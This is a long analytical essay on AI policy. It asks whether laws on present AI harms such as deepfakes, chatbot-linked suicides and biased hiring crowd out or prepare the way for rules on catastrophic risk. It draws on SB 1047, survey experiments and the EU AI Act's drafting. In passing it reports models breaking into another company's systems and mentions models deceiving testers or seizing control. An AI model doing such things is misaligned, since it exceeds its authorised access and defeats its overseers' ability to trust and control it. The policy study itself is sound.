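# Whether regulating present AI harms helps or hinders the governance of catastrophic AI risks

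## The claim that rules for present AI harms displace rules for catastrophic risks

Legislatures in the United States and Europe have passed a growing number of laws on artificial intelligence (AI) since the early 2020s. Many of these laws respond to harms that have already happened, such as faked sexual images or a hiring program that marked women down. Others are meant to prevent disasters that have not happened, such as an AI system helping someone build a biological weapon. AI policy researchers disagree about how the two kinds of law affect each other. Some argue that laws about present harms use up the attention and goodwill that laws about disasters will need. Others argue that laws about present harms supply the public support, legal tools and trained officials for laws about disasters.

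A *present harm* is an injury or wrong that AI systems already cause in identifiable cases. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) reports that Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old, died by suicide in February 2024 after becoming deeply attached to a chatbot on Character.AI. A *catastrophic risk* is the possibility of an event, or a build-up of events, that kills or injures very many people, does damage on a national scale or worse, or ends human control. One example would be an attack using a virus that an AI system helped design.

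A *harm-based rule* responds to a present harm and applies to a particular use, type of product or output. One example is the federal TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, whether real or AI-generated. Tutor (2025) holds it up as a model in *The Blueprint to Passing AI and Social Media Regulations*. Another example is Colorado's law requiring developers and deployers of high-risk AI systems to prevent algorithmic discrimination (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). A *frontier rule* applies to developers of the most capable models and addresses catastrophic risk. California's SB 1047 would have required such developers to write and follow safety protocols, build in a means of shutdown, and take “reasonable care” to avoid causing or enabling harms such as biological weapons or attacks on critical infrastructure (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). The next bills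 in California and New York, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, put more emphasis on transparency and dropped some of the most disputed provisions, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

*Crowding-out* is the claim that harm-based rules make frontier rules less likely, later or weaker. Eight members of California's congressional delegation wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom asking him to veto SB 1047. Their letter, quoted in The New Republic's *Risk Assessment*, objected that the bill dwelt on hypothetical dangers while “largely ignoring demonstrable AI risks” such as discrimination and deepfakes. Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024. The letter cited present harms, rather than existing rules about them, as a reason to oppose the bill, but this kind of argument would be expected if crowding-out occurs.

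The opposite claim, called *groundwork*, is that harm-based rules make frontier rules more likely, earlier or stronger. Setzer's mother, Megan Garcia, wrote to a Florida senator in 2025 to oppose a provision that would have stopped states from passing any AI regulation for ten years, as Futurism reported. She opposed it because of chatbots, but it would have blocked state frontier rules too, so a campaign about chatbot harms also defended states' ability to legislate on catastrophic risks.

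### Why a gradual rise in capability sharpens the question

The dispute matters only if AI improves slowly enough for small harms to come first. In a 2011 debate, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, described a small team in a basement whose program improves itself and overtakes the rest of the world within weeks or hours. In that scenario, the disaster would come before any series of chatbot lawsuits, so there would be little harm-based law to help or hinder the governance of catastrophic risks. Barnett (2023), in *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*, considers that scenario very unlikely and expects capabilities to rise continuously and noticeably over years.

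If Barnett is right, many small incidents will come before any large one, and legislatures respond to what they have seen. By the time a system can do damage on a national scale, they will already have written definitions, created agencies and set budgets with weaker systems in mind. Concerns about present harms and about more capable systems already overlapped in 2026. Homeland Security News Wire's *How Should AI Be Regulated?* discusses both the settlement of Garcia's lawsuit that January and the July incident in which OpenAI's models broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face.

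A long record of small harms can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine times without disaster before it broke apart in 1986, and Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, cite that record as one reason engineers neglected safety warnings. The damage from regulating late may also be hard to undo. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes ways governments would lose the option of restraining AI development at all, and on that account a frontier rule adopted ten years late might be no more useful than having no rule.

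### Five channels, each with a counterpart

Rules for present AI harms could crowd out rules for catastrophic risks by using up political attention. Legislative time is finite, and a politician who has voted for one AI bill can tell voters that the problem is being handled. But rules for present harms could also lay the groundwork for later rules by building public support. Congress saw more than 150 AI bills in its 2023–2025 term, and none had as much backing as the TAKE IT DOWN Act. Brookings' *Addressing overlooked AI harms beyond the TAKE IT DOWN Act* attributes that backing to a highly visible and emotionally salient harm. It is uncertain whether such support would extend to larger dangers. Barnett recounts a disagreement about a fictional forecast by Marius Hobbhahn, in which an AI-made virus kills about a thousand people and the public forgets it as quickly as an oil spill. Stefan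 Schubert replied that people would react far more strongly, because oil spills are familiar, while AI is new and growing more powerful every year. Survey experiments on public concern test a milder version of this question.

Most published arguments about scarce attention make the opposite claim, that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct this "Distraction Argument" premise by premise and find it largely unsupported. They reply that attention is not always zero-sum, and that interest in AI ethics held steady or grew while discussion of existential risk was rising. (Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a pause in AI development.) Part of their evidence is that Newsom signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed SB 1047. This counts against the claim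 that attention to catastrophic risks crowds out present harms, but it is also what we would expect to see if rules for present harms displaced rules for catastrophic risks.

Legal definitions can remain in force after the systems that lawmakers had in mind are gone. The GUARD Act, a federal bill on chatbots and children, relies on the term "AI companion". According to Tech Policy Press' *AI Is Not Social Media. New Child Safety Laws Should Reflect That*, the bill defines this as a chatbot that simulates a sustained relationship and, for example, keeps giving responses that suggest affection for the user. That definition fits Character.AI well enough, but it does not obviously apply to an agent (an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools) that breaks into a computer network.

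The European Union's AI Act has a similar mismatch. Its drafters started with systems built for a specific purpose and added a section on general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. As the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* points out, they did not adapt the definition of a "serious incident" for the new section, which relies on it. The definition depends on outcomes, including a death or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. It would cover many catastrophes once they had happened, but not a dangerous near miss with none of the listed outcomes.

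Lawmakers can also amend an existing statute. In *The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, Tokson, Arbel and Lin (2024) argue that lawmakers with AI rules in place can respond to new threats without starting from scratch, and that a power to screen models before release, adopted for present harms, would also help regulators find dangerous models. But reusing rules carries risks. Barnett gives the example of the 1998 US copyright statute, which made it illegal to bypass digital locks even where nobody infringed a copyright and which, some critics argue, discouraged research on cryptography.

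If an expensive law on discrimination provokes a backlash against AI regulation in general, frontier rules may be lost too. Companies and investors who object to AI rules do not always distinguish one kind from another. Arnold and Toner (2024), in *AI Regulation’s Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside*, mention a venture capitalist's manifesto that lists both existential risk and tech ethics under the heading “The Enemy”. R Street Institute's *America’s AI future lies in the hands of California’s governor* argues that states like California burden innovation with broad precautionary rules, and that regulation should address concrete risks as they emerge.

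Rules for present harms lay groundwork for rules on catastrophic risks because companies learn how to comply. Tokson and colleagues give the example of red teaming, in which testers try to provoke a model into misbehaving. A developer that has to check for toxic outputs also learns how easily people can manipulate the model and how much dangerous information it holds. A firm that already has a red team has less to fear from a rule on frontier models. A law that costs companies little may even earn goodwill. Tutor, of the conservative Heritage Foundation, takes the TAKE IT DOWN Act as proof that targeted AI rules need not derail innovation.

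An agency can act only within its mandate, and one that examines discrimination in lending has no obvious reason to check whether a model can design a toxin. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes a "risk fragmentation problem", in which separate frameworks for social and catastrophic risks leave gaps where dangers build up unnoticed. Arnold and Toner, however, describe the lead federal agencies for the 2023 executive order on AI as typically underfunded and short of staff who understand the technology, and every kind of AI regulator needs such staff. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, also want institutions that reduce existing risks and can take on new ones.

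Measurement may be the least visible of the channels through which rules for present harms could displace rules for catastrophic risks. Regulators can count deepfake complaints but have no comparable data on a plot that no one has yet attempted. Casper and colleagues warn that a policy of waiting for evidence neglects whatever is hard to measure or has no precedent. They cite Ren and colleagues (2024), who found that many benchmarks for harmlessness mostly reflected a model's general capabilities. Arnold and Toner, however, propose a public incident-reporting system with government funding and investigatory powers, as in aviation, partly because present failures may reveal how stronger systems will fail. That works only to the extent that small and large failures share causes. An investigator could plausibly learn something about graver deception from a model that deceives its testers on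 a trivial task, but probably not from a tally of faked images.

### What each claim predicts

| Crowding-out channel and groundwork counterpart | Expected if crowding-out is true | Expected if groundwork is true |
|---|---|---|
| Limited attention; public support | Frontier bills stall in sessions that produce harm-based laws, and opponents call those laws sufficient | Lawmakers who win a harm-based law go on to sponsor frontier bills |
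| Definitions fitted to past systems; reusable powers | New systems fall outside the old wording, and legislatures start again | Frontier rules arrive as amendments or borrow existing powers |
| Backlash over costs; tested compliance | Repeals and federal bars sweep away frontier rules along with costly harm-based ones | Companies meet frontier duties with staff and procedures they already have |
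| Narrow mandates; staffed institutions | Agencies lack the authority or skill to examine dangerous capabilities | The same agencies take on frontier work |
| Metrics that track the wrong danger; incident reporting | Official figures improve while warnings of larger failures go unrecorded | Reports of small failures prompt rules against large ones |

Observations of this kind help but are not conclusive, because both claims compare what happened with what would have happened without the harm-based rules, which nobody can observe. Suppose a state passes a deepfake law and, two years later, a frontier AI law. The deepfake law may have made the frontier law easier to pass or delayed it by two years, or growing worry about AI may have produced both. A state with only the deepfake law is no easier to interpret, because without it the state might have had no AI law at all.

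Newsom's veto is ambiguous in the same way. Swoboda and colleagues report that he objected to the burden on California's companies and to the bill's neglect of smaller, specialised models. He might have vetoed it even if he had no other AI bills to consider. The remaining evidence is indirect, chiefly the reasons lawmakers gave at the time and the wording copied from one statute into another. Comparisons between similar places with different rules would be stronger evidence, where they exist.

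### Who argues what

Tokson and colleagues argue that the choice between addressing present and future AI harms is a false one. They reason that serious harms of both kinds require oversight at every major stage, from design through training to changes after release, so many of the necessary steps are the same. They also argue that fear of catastrophe can win over people who are not moved by concerns about discrimination and privacy, and that getting AI risk onto the political agenda is the difficult step, made harder by infighting.

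The false-choice argument holds much better for broad, systemic rules than for the rules that incidents have tended to produce. Prescreening and red teaming would address both present harms and catastrophic risks, but legislatures have mostly passed narrower laws. State deepfake laws concentrate on election material and pornography, according to Institute for Law & AI's *Mapping AI Policy*, and they require disclaimers or prohibit the images. A ban on distributing an image gives no official the power to inspect a model.

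Arnold and Toner are less confident that the interests will combine on their own. They want the two camps to campaign together for measures both can accept, such as independent audits, disclosure and clear liability. After the veto of SB 1047, some of the bill's supporters considered a broader alliance. Hyperdimensional's *What Comes After SB 1047?* quotes the podcast host Rob Wiblin asking whether they should join a “popular front” for an omnibus bill, and presents the prospect as a threat of sprawling regulation. An alliance can therefore widen support while also provoking the backlash over costs.

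Some critics still reject efforts to reconcile work on present harms with work on existential risk. Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, recommend ordinary risk management, which ranks dangers by likelihood and impact and responds to each in proportion. They concede that this will not satisfy the linguist Emily Bender, who has said that people focused on existential risk are “not natural allies” of those who work on present harms.

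Barnett expects society to adapt gradually, with stricter and broader rules as systems improve. He gave a 60 to 90 per cent chance that the United States would adopt sensible requirements for detecting deception in the most powerful models before 2035. His larger worry was badly designed regulation. But his evidence, which included the 2023 executive order and the British AI safety summit, showed governments reacting to impressive language models more than to injuries, so his forecast could come true even if harm-based rules contributed nothing. Governments can also reverse course. By 2025 the Trump administration was calling, in its AI Action Plan, for the removal of “red tape and onerous regulation”, as Homeland Security News Wire notes.

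Others defend harm-centred law on its own merits. The legal scholar writing in Homeland Security News Wire would base legal duties on the interests AI can threaten, such as privacy, autonomy, equality and safety, and apply those duties across different technologies. On this view, protecting people is enough to justify a deepfake law. If the law were shown to crowd out rules for catastrophic risks, that would be a drawback to weigh, not a reason to abandon it. The approach is weakest where an injured person's claim comes too late to matter. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) makes this point about catastrophic and irreversible damage, for which remedies after the event may be inadequate and past data too scarce to estimate a probability.

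### Harms that accumulate

Everything so far assumes that present harms and catastrophic risks are separate. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that this distinction is arbitrary and that the field should judge all efforts to reduce harm from AI on their merits. Kasirzadeh's objection is more fundamental, because she argues that present harms can cause a catastrophe.

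She distinguishes two routes to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a decline from which humanity cannot recover. A *decisive* risk is the possibility of an abrupt, large-scale event, typically caused by a superintelligent system. An *accumulative* risk comes from smaller disruptions that build up and weaken society's resilience until a trigger causes a collapse. She compares these disruptions to greenhouse gas emissions, which are individually minor but add up to a serious problem. In her scenario for 2040, years of manipulation, insecurity, mass surveillance, economic disruption and eroded rights have left institutions fragile. An AI-driven cyberattack then takes down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, unrest spreads among people who already distrust what they see and hear, and governments absorbed in their own crises fail to coordinate a response.

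Kasirzadeh's scenario is a thought experiment. She anticipates the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity, and answers that the modern world is far more tightly connected, as the COVID-19 pandemic showed. This makes a global collapse more credible, but it does not show that recovery would be impossible. She calls for monitoring and simulation in response to the objection that nobody could predict such interactions.

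If Kasirzadeh is right, rules on manipulation, surveillance and privacy already help prevent catastrophe, so for these dangers there is largely no need to ask whether rules for present harms displace rules for catastrophic risks or prepare the way for them. Her argument covers the slow failure of political and economic systems. It may also apply to a gradual loss of human control, since *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty, 2025) suggests that replacing human labour could weaken people's influence as voters, consumers and participants in society. It does not cover a superintelligent system that seizes control, or an engineered pathogen released into a healthy and well-governed society, because either could happen without society being weakened first. For these decisive risks, Kasirzadeh proposes central controls and international monitoring modelled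 on nuclear non-proliferation. For accumulative risks, she proposes a network of sector regulators who share data, much as financial supervisors watch for systemic risk.

Even if catastrophe comes from accumulated harms, rules for present harms may fall short if each rule addresses only one harm. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) criticises current regulation for treating risks as attributes of individual systems and their effects as relatively local. This approach leaves out the interactions that the collapse in Kasirzadeh's scenario depends on. Moreover, the trigger in her scenario is an attack on critical infrastructure, one of the harms that SB 1047 named.

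## Whether attention to one kind of AI risk reduces attention to the other

The claim that harm-based rules use up attention rests on the long-standing idea in political science that a legislature can deal seriously with only a few subjects at once. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones developed this idea in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993). They found that most policies barely change for years while specialists and interest groups manage them out of public view, and then change a great deal in a short time once they attract wider attention.

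John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) explains why advocates find the timing of legislation hard to control. A law becomes possible when officials recognise a problem, a workable proposal is ready and the political mood is favourable, and these conditions seldom coincide for long. Advocates therefore keep proposals in reserve and attach them to whatever problem has just become pressing.

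A problem often becomes pressing because of a *focusing event*, a sudden and visible harm that moves an issue onto the lawmaking agenda. Thomas Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in *After Disaster* (1997) and found that these events changed the agenda more where an organised group was ready to use them.

Present AI harms supply focusing events much more readily than catastrophic risks do. Lawmakers can point to a teenager's suicide, with a named victim, a family and a lawsuit, but not to an engineered pandemic that has not happened. If openings for legislation are scarce, laws on chatbots and deepfakes will tend to fill them. But Kingdon also described spillover, in which success on one subject creates an opening for a neighbouring one. Deregulation in the United States spread from airlines to trucking in this way, after politicians had learned that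 it could succeed politically. Agenda-setting theory therefore allows that attention to present harms could either crowd out catastrophic risk or prepare the way for action on it. The outcome depends largely on whether lawmakers see catastrophic risk as a related problem to address next or as part of one they have already dealt with.

### What warnings of extinction do to concern about present harms

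The best-known experiments on competition between AI risks test the distraction argument, the claim that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. *Nature*'s editors made this argument in a 2023 editorial, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes. A House of Lords committee also said that apocalyptic fears must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

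Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether attention to existential risk reduces attention to present harms. They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants recruited through Prolific, a survey recruitment platform. The samples were 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five headlines with short opening texts about existential risks from AI, another read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read no headlines. To keep the style constant, Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*.

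Participants then rated statements about existential risks, immediate risks and benefits, judging whether AI could cause each outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how large its impact would be. The table gives the estimated effect of the existential-risk headlines in points on the rating scale, with p-values in brackets. The p-values are corrected for the number of tests, which matters because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance.

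| What participants rated | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks, 1–5 scale | +0.28 (under 0.01) | – | +0.25 (0.01) |
| The same, 1–10 scale | – | – | +0.31 (0.25) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks, 1–5 scale | +0.18 (under 0.01) | – | +0.12 (0.22) |
| The same, 1–10 scale | – | – | +0.14 (0.56) |
| Likelihood of immediate risks, 1–10 scale | – | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
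| Impact of immediate risks, 1–10 scale | – | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

Reading about existential risk raised belief in AI's capacity for catastrophe by roughly a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. It did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms, and in the first study it increased that concern. The only result that favours the distraction hypothesis is a 0.42-point fall in the perceived impact of immediate harms in Study 2. That estimate narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance after correction, and the fall did not recur in the larger Study 3, although that study had no British participants. In Study 3, participants in every group thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones and rated their impacts about equally.

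These ratings cannot show whether attention is scarce, because a participant can rate one worry higher without rating another lower. A committee that spends a month on deepfakes, however, has a month less for everything else. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes cautiously concluded that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. A later review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulatory attention.

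The result also doesn't show whether reading about immediate harms reduces concern about existential risks, which is the question that matters for crowding-out. The effect could differ in that direction, because learning that AI might end humanity could make a biased hiring program seem more sinister, while reading about biased hiring might make extinction seem like a distraction. Some participants in the experiments read only about immediate harms and then rated existential risks, but the regression results in Hoes and Gilardi's article concern the existential-risk headlines. The data are public, so another researcher could estimate the missing effect, though the estimate would describe only voters, and only after a few minutes' reading.

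### Funding, searches and policy after the warnings of 2023

Events in the spring of 2023 allow a rough test outside the laboratory. Within about ten weeks, the Future of Life Institute called for a pause in training the most capable models, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton left Google to warn about AI, and hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement on the risk of extinction. If the total money and attention for AI risks were fixed, groups working on present harms should have lost some of both.

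Funding for work on present harms held up. In 2021 the Ford Foundation granted $570,000 over five years to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. In August 2023 it granted the League $1.33 million over three years. That November, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on present harms. Policy did not obviously shift away from these harms either. President Biden's executive order in October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses, and members of Congress introduced bills on deepfakes and workers' rights. The British AI safety summit in November fits the distraction claim better, since three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential danger. But its organisers said existing international and national processes were better suited to the other harms.

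Search data are less clear. A simple statistical model of Google searches since January 2022 adjusts for general interest in AI. In this model, a rise of one standard deviation in searches about existential risk is associated with a fall of about 0.3 in searches about copyright and a rise of about 0.3 in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League. Most of the other estimates are indistinguishable from zero. The model assumes that no unmeasured event drives several of these searches at once, which is hard to believe given how much AI news there was.

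This evidence is weak. Foundations often take months to decide on a grant, so awards made in August may reflect priorities set before the warnings. Searches and social-media followings are poor measures of press coverage, and nobody has measured how much committee time each kind of risk received. A larger problem is that ChatGPT had made every AI subject more prominent. Swoboda and colleagues use this point against the distraction argument, suggesting that ChatGPT, rather than talk of extinction, explains the surge in AI investment. But it also weakens the evidence that attention wasn't diverted, because present harms could have gained attention overall but less than they would have without the talk of extinction. The 2023 record rules out little beyond a collapse in support for work on present harms.

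Some critics who made the distraction argument have changed their minds, including the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who has since said that he was wrong. He considers two possible effects, one on individual opinion and one on the coalitions that influence policy, and thinks that neither has appeared. In his view, campaigners on safety and on ethics have often benefited from each other's work since the 2023 executive order, despite being unwilling to cooperate.

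*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) plots worldwide Google searches for "AI extinction", "AI suicide" and "AI regulation". In August 2025, when newspapers reported the suicide of 16-year-old Adam Raine, searches about AI suicide jumped and searches for regulation rose from almost nothing. Searches for extinction also rose, though they would be expected to fall if attention to present harms crowded out attention to catastrophic risk. But this is a single month, and OpenAI's release of GPT-5 that month could account for some of the interest.

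### Which warnings move people to act

If attention to present harms does not reduce concern about catastrophe, campaigners might use those harms to build public pressure for AI regulation in general. Trippenbach and colleagues, who work for organisations that want stronger public engagement with AI risk, argue that this is the only realistic route. They say that industry lobbying will decide AI policy unless the public applies pressure, and that warnings of extinction have not produced that pressure.

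In an October 2025 survey, 1,063 Americans judged which messages would make them most likely to sign a petition or contact a representative. The survey used 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each respondent saw 15 random sets of four and picked the most and least compelling message in each. This method forces people to choose, whereas an ordinary rating scale would let them approve of everything. Messages about jobs scored highest on average, and messages about children also did well. Weapons of mass destruction came in the middle, followed by inequality and mental health, with existential risk last.

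Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the result to people's reluctance to think about death, their poor grasp of exponential growth and their difficulty engaging with dangers unlike anything they have experienced. They acknowledge that no experiment has directly shown these mechanisms at work in responses to AI. However, *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, did affect public opinion. They attribute this to viewers having seen pictures of Hiroshima and, in many cases, having lived through the Second World War. On this account, people are held back more by the unfamiliarity of the danger than by its scale, and a serious AI accident could make it familiar.

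A British trial using another method had a similar result for extinction. Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, ran the trial in March 2026, having written in its Manifund funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, that almost no research existed on the question. In the trial, 3,467 adults read about different AI harms and then reported how willing they were to act. On an index of their answers, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. Job losses did much worse than in the American study, so campaigners cannot assume that the same present harm will work everywhere. In Trippenbach and colleagues' own focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but often saw retraining as their own responsibility rather than a political matter.

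Warnings of extinction can still persuade people who come to hear them. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports surveys of 89 people who attended a talk at Harvard about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from unimpeded AI development rose from 50 to 70 per cent. Among those with little prior knowledge, 60 per cent raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. But the audience had chosen to attend and was already worried. The surveys also recorded beliefs immediately after the talk and did not measure what anyone did later.

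Catastrophic risk can also be described without mentioning extinction. The dangers that SB 1047 named are closer to the weapons messages that came in the middle of the American ranking, and those messages did best among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. According to *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, stories with identifiable victims raised concern about AI risk more than statistical accounts did. Part of the advantage of present harms may therefore come from how they are presented, and a campaign for frontier rules could use the same kind of stories.

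### Whether support carries over

A parent who signs a petition about chatbots does not necessarily support safety tests for models that could help design a virus. None of the message tests tracked whether people who supported action on one kind of risk went on to support action on the other. In the Social Change Lab trial, more than a quarter of participants signed a petition calling for AI regulation, but a signature does not show which rules the signer would defend when companies object to the cost.

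Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that concern about suicides linked to chatbots could lead to measures useful against both present harms and catastrophic risks, such as testing before release and protection for whistleblowers. They compare this with the way campaigns on air quality, biodiversity and energy security merged into a single environmental cause. Santosh Harish, an air pollution specialist, has similarly described how rich countries took up climate change after bringing dirty air under control. Their work on air pollution may have laid the groundwork for action on climate change, but those countries were also growing richer and learning more about the climate, and either could explain the order.

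They acknowledge that the process could also stop early. Lawmakers might settle for age limits or content warnings that calm the public without creating any capacity to examine models, and companies might portray the whole subject as a moral panic. The first possibility is a mild form of crowding-out, since the opportunity to act would pass without addressing the larger problem.

Laws can expand beyond the harm that prompted them but tend to stay within the same subject, as Britain's Online Safety Act illustrates. Public anger over the death of Molly Russell, a teenager who had seen harmful material on Instagram, helped produce a broad law, enforced by Ofcom, with a list of offences that ministers can extend. The government later moved to bring AI chatbots under it. Those additions still concern what users see and share. Extending the law to a developer's precautions against biological weapons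 would require a different kind of duty, and probably different staff.

Protest movements have had similar trouble combining their causes. Waging Nonviolence (2025) found that protests over particular AI harms had stayed local and had not grown into action on systemic risk. Opposition to data centres is now much larger than any march about extinction, but the opponents mainly want to protect water supplies and landscapes and keep electricity bills down. Residents of one Pennsylvania town gathered more than 1,800 signatures and stopped a data centre, but this placed no new duty on AI developers.

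A London march in February 2026 was meant to bring the groups together. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to frontier development, organised it with Pull the Plug, a new group that wants citizens' assemblies to decide how AI develops. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* reports about 300 people at the peak, compared with a few dozen at a PauseAI protest the previous summer. Speakers addressed extinction, corporate power and autonomous weapons, while many marchers talked about data centres and artists' livelihoods. They could all support the demand to slow down, which is easier than agreeing on what a law should require.

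Mass support may matter less for rules on frontier AI than Trippenbach and colleagues suppose. ControlAI, a British campaign group, had three full-time staff when it persuaded more than a hundred parliamentarians to support AI safety measures publicly, and it did so by talking about extinction. Lawmakers can evidently take up the subject without a popular movement, but Britain's AI bill stalled despite their support.

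## The EU AI Act: risk tiers by use, and the late rules for general-purpose models

The European Union has a statute that imposes duties on frontier developers, which Britain still lacks. That statute, the AI Act, began in April 2021 as a proposal from the European Commission, the EU's executive, to regulate uses of AI such as automated hiring, credit scoring and facial recognition. The proposal had no rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks and which other companies can build into their products. Negotiators added those rules over the next two and a half years, against resistance from three of the largest member states. Because the rules on present harms and the rules on frontier models went through the same negotiation, the successive drafts are unusually good evidence of how one affected the other.

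### A system's tier depends on its intended purpose

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021) divides AI systems into four tiers. It prohibits a few practices, such as social scoring by public authorities. It permits high-risk systems on strict conditions. For a third tier, it requires only disclosure, so that people know when they are talking to a machine or looking at a deepfake. It places almost no new obligations on other systems, such as spam filters.

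A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that already needs independent checks, such as a medical device, or because its use is listed in an annex to the Act, which covers areas such as recruitment, education, credit and policing. The provider must then manage risks, check training data, keep records and arrange for human oversight. Once the system passes an assessment against these requirements, the provider attaches the CE mark, which is also used on toys and kettles. National market surveillance authorities can order a dangerous system off the market. Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues (2026), in *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources*, count 87 separate requirements in this tier and compare the Act's structure with that of other EU product-safety laws.

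Product-safety law works only if the regulator knows what a product is for. The Act calls this the "intended purpose", meaning the use that the provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. Software for ranking job applicants has a clear intended purpose. Recruitment is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the company that makes the software must check its training data for bias.

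A large language model can rank the same applicants if someone pastes in their CVs. It can also write a sonnet or explain how to grow a virus in a laboratory. Its developer doesn't sell it for any of these tasks in particular, so it matches no entry on the list of high-risk uses and faces few or no duties. If a recruitment firm builds a product on the model, the firm becomes the provider of a high-risk system and is responsible for training data it has never seen. No one has to answer for the model's advice on viruses, because explaining microbiology is not a listed use.

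The Commission could have added more uses to the list, but that would have helped only with systems offered for dangerous uses. Catastrophic misuse is more likely to come from an ability that the developer never advertised.

### The Council first exempted general-purpose systems

The Council of the EU, where member-state governments negotiate laws, took up this problem a year before ChatGPT appeared. Slovenia's government, which then chaired the talks, proposed leaving developers out. The Council's first redraft, *Proposal for a Regulation* (2021), kept the Commission's title but added Article 52a, under which putting a general-purpose system on the market would not by itself bring it under the law. Anyone who then gave the system a regulated purpose would count as its provider and take on all the duties. The redraft added in a non-binding explanatory recital that suppliers of pre-trained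 models should cooperate with such firms "as appropriate".

France took over the Council presidency in January 2022 and took the opposite approach. Its May 2022 text set requirements for general-purpose systems, including open-source software, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, French EU Council Presidency defines requirements for general purpose systems*. The Czech presidency came next and softened the plan. In its third draft, the Council of the EU stopped applying the high-risk requirements directly and left the details to an implementing act, a secondary rule that the Commission writes under member states' supervision.

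EU governments adopted their common position on 6 December 2022. Under the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation* (2022), any general-purpose system that "may be used" for a high-risk purpose would have to meet the high-risk requirements, after the Commission had taken up to 18 months to specify how they would apply. A developer would be exempt if it ruled out all high-risk uses in its instructions, in good faith and without strong reason to expect misuse.

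The Council still judged danger by the list of high-risk uses. Developers of general-purpose systems were to read "intended purpose" in the high-risk rules as "possible use" as a high-risk system. A developer that forbade hiring, lending and the other listed uses might have avoided the requirements, even if its model contained extensive knowledge about viruses. So although governments had begun to regulate general-purpose AI before ChatGPT, their text extended the harm-based rules and did little about catastrophic risk.

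Some companies objected even to that. On 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT, the employers' federation BusinessEurope (2022) protested that setting broad rules for general-purpose systems "defies the logic" of the Act's risk-based approach and noted that the Commission's draft had none. It predicted that Europe would lose access to products that use general-purpose AI in high-risk areas and asked for an impact assessment first.

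### Parliament turned to the model itself, and three governments objected

The European Parliament had not yet settled its position when ChatGPT appeared. In June 2023 it voted for a new Article 28b on foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data that other developers can adapt. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation* (2023), a briefing for governments, compares Parliament's approach with the Council's. The Council regulated general-purpose systems that might be used in high-risk ways and left the details for later, whereas Parliament regulated the models themselves, before anyone had built them into products, and wrote the duties into the law.

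Article 28b applied to foundation models of every size. It required developers to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. These were mostly the Act's existing concerns, but Article 28b made the companies that train models responsible for addressing them. The risk tiers had placed no such duty on model developers, and a rule on catastrophic risk would need one.

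Some governments thought the article too broad. A Parliament official told TIME that the Commission, as mediator, suggested two tiers, with light duties for most models and heavier ones for the most capable. Spain, which then chaired the Council, supported the idea. On 9 November 2023 a working meeting broke down when France, Germany and Italy rejected it. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) attributed their opposition to pressure from domestic AI companies and warned that it could jeopardise the entire Act. The companies with the most at stake were Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, which were both training large models in competition with much richer American firms.

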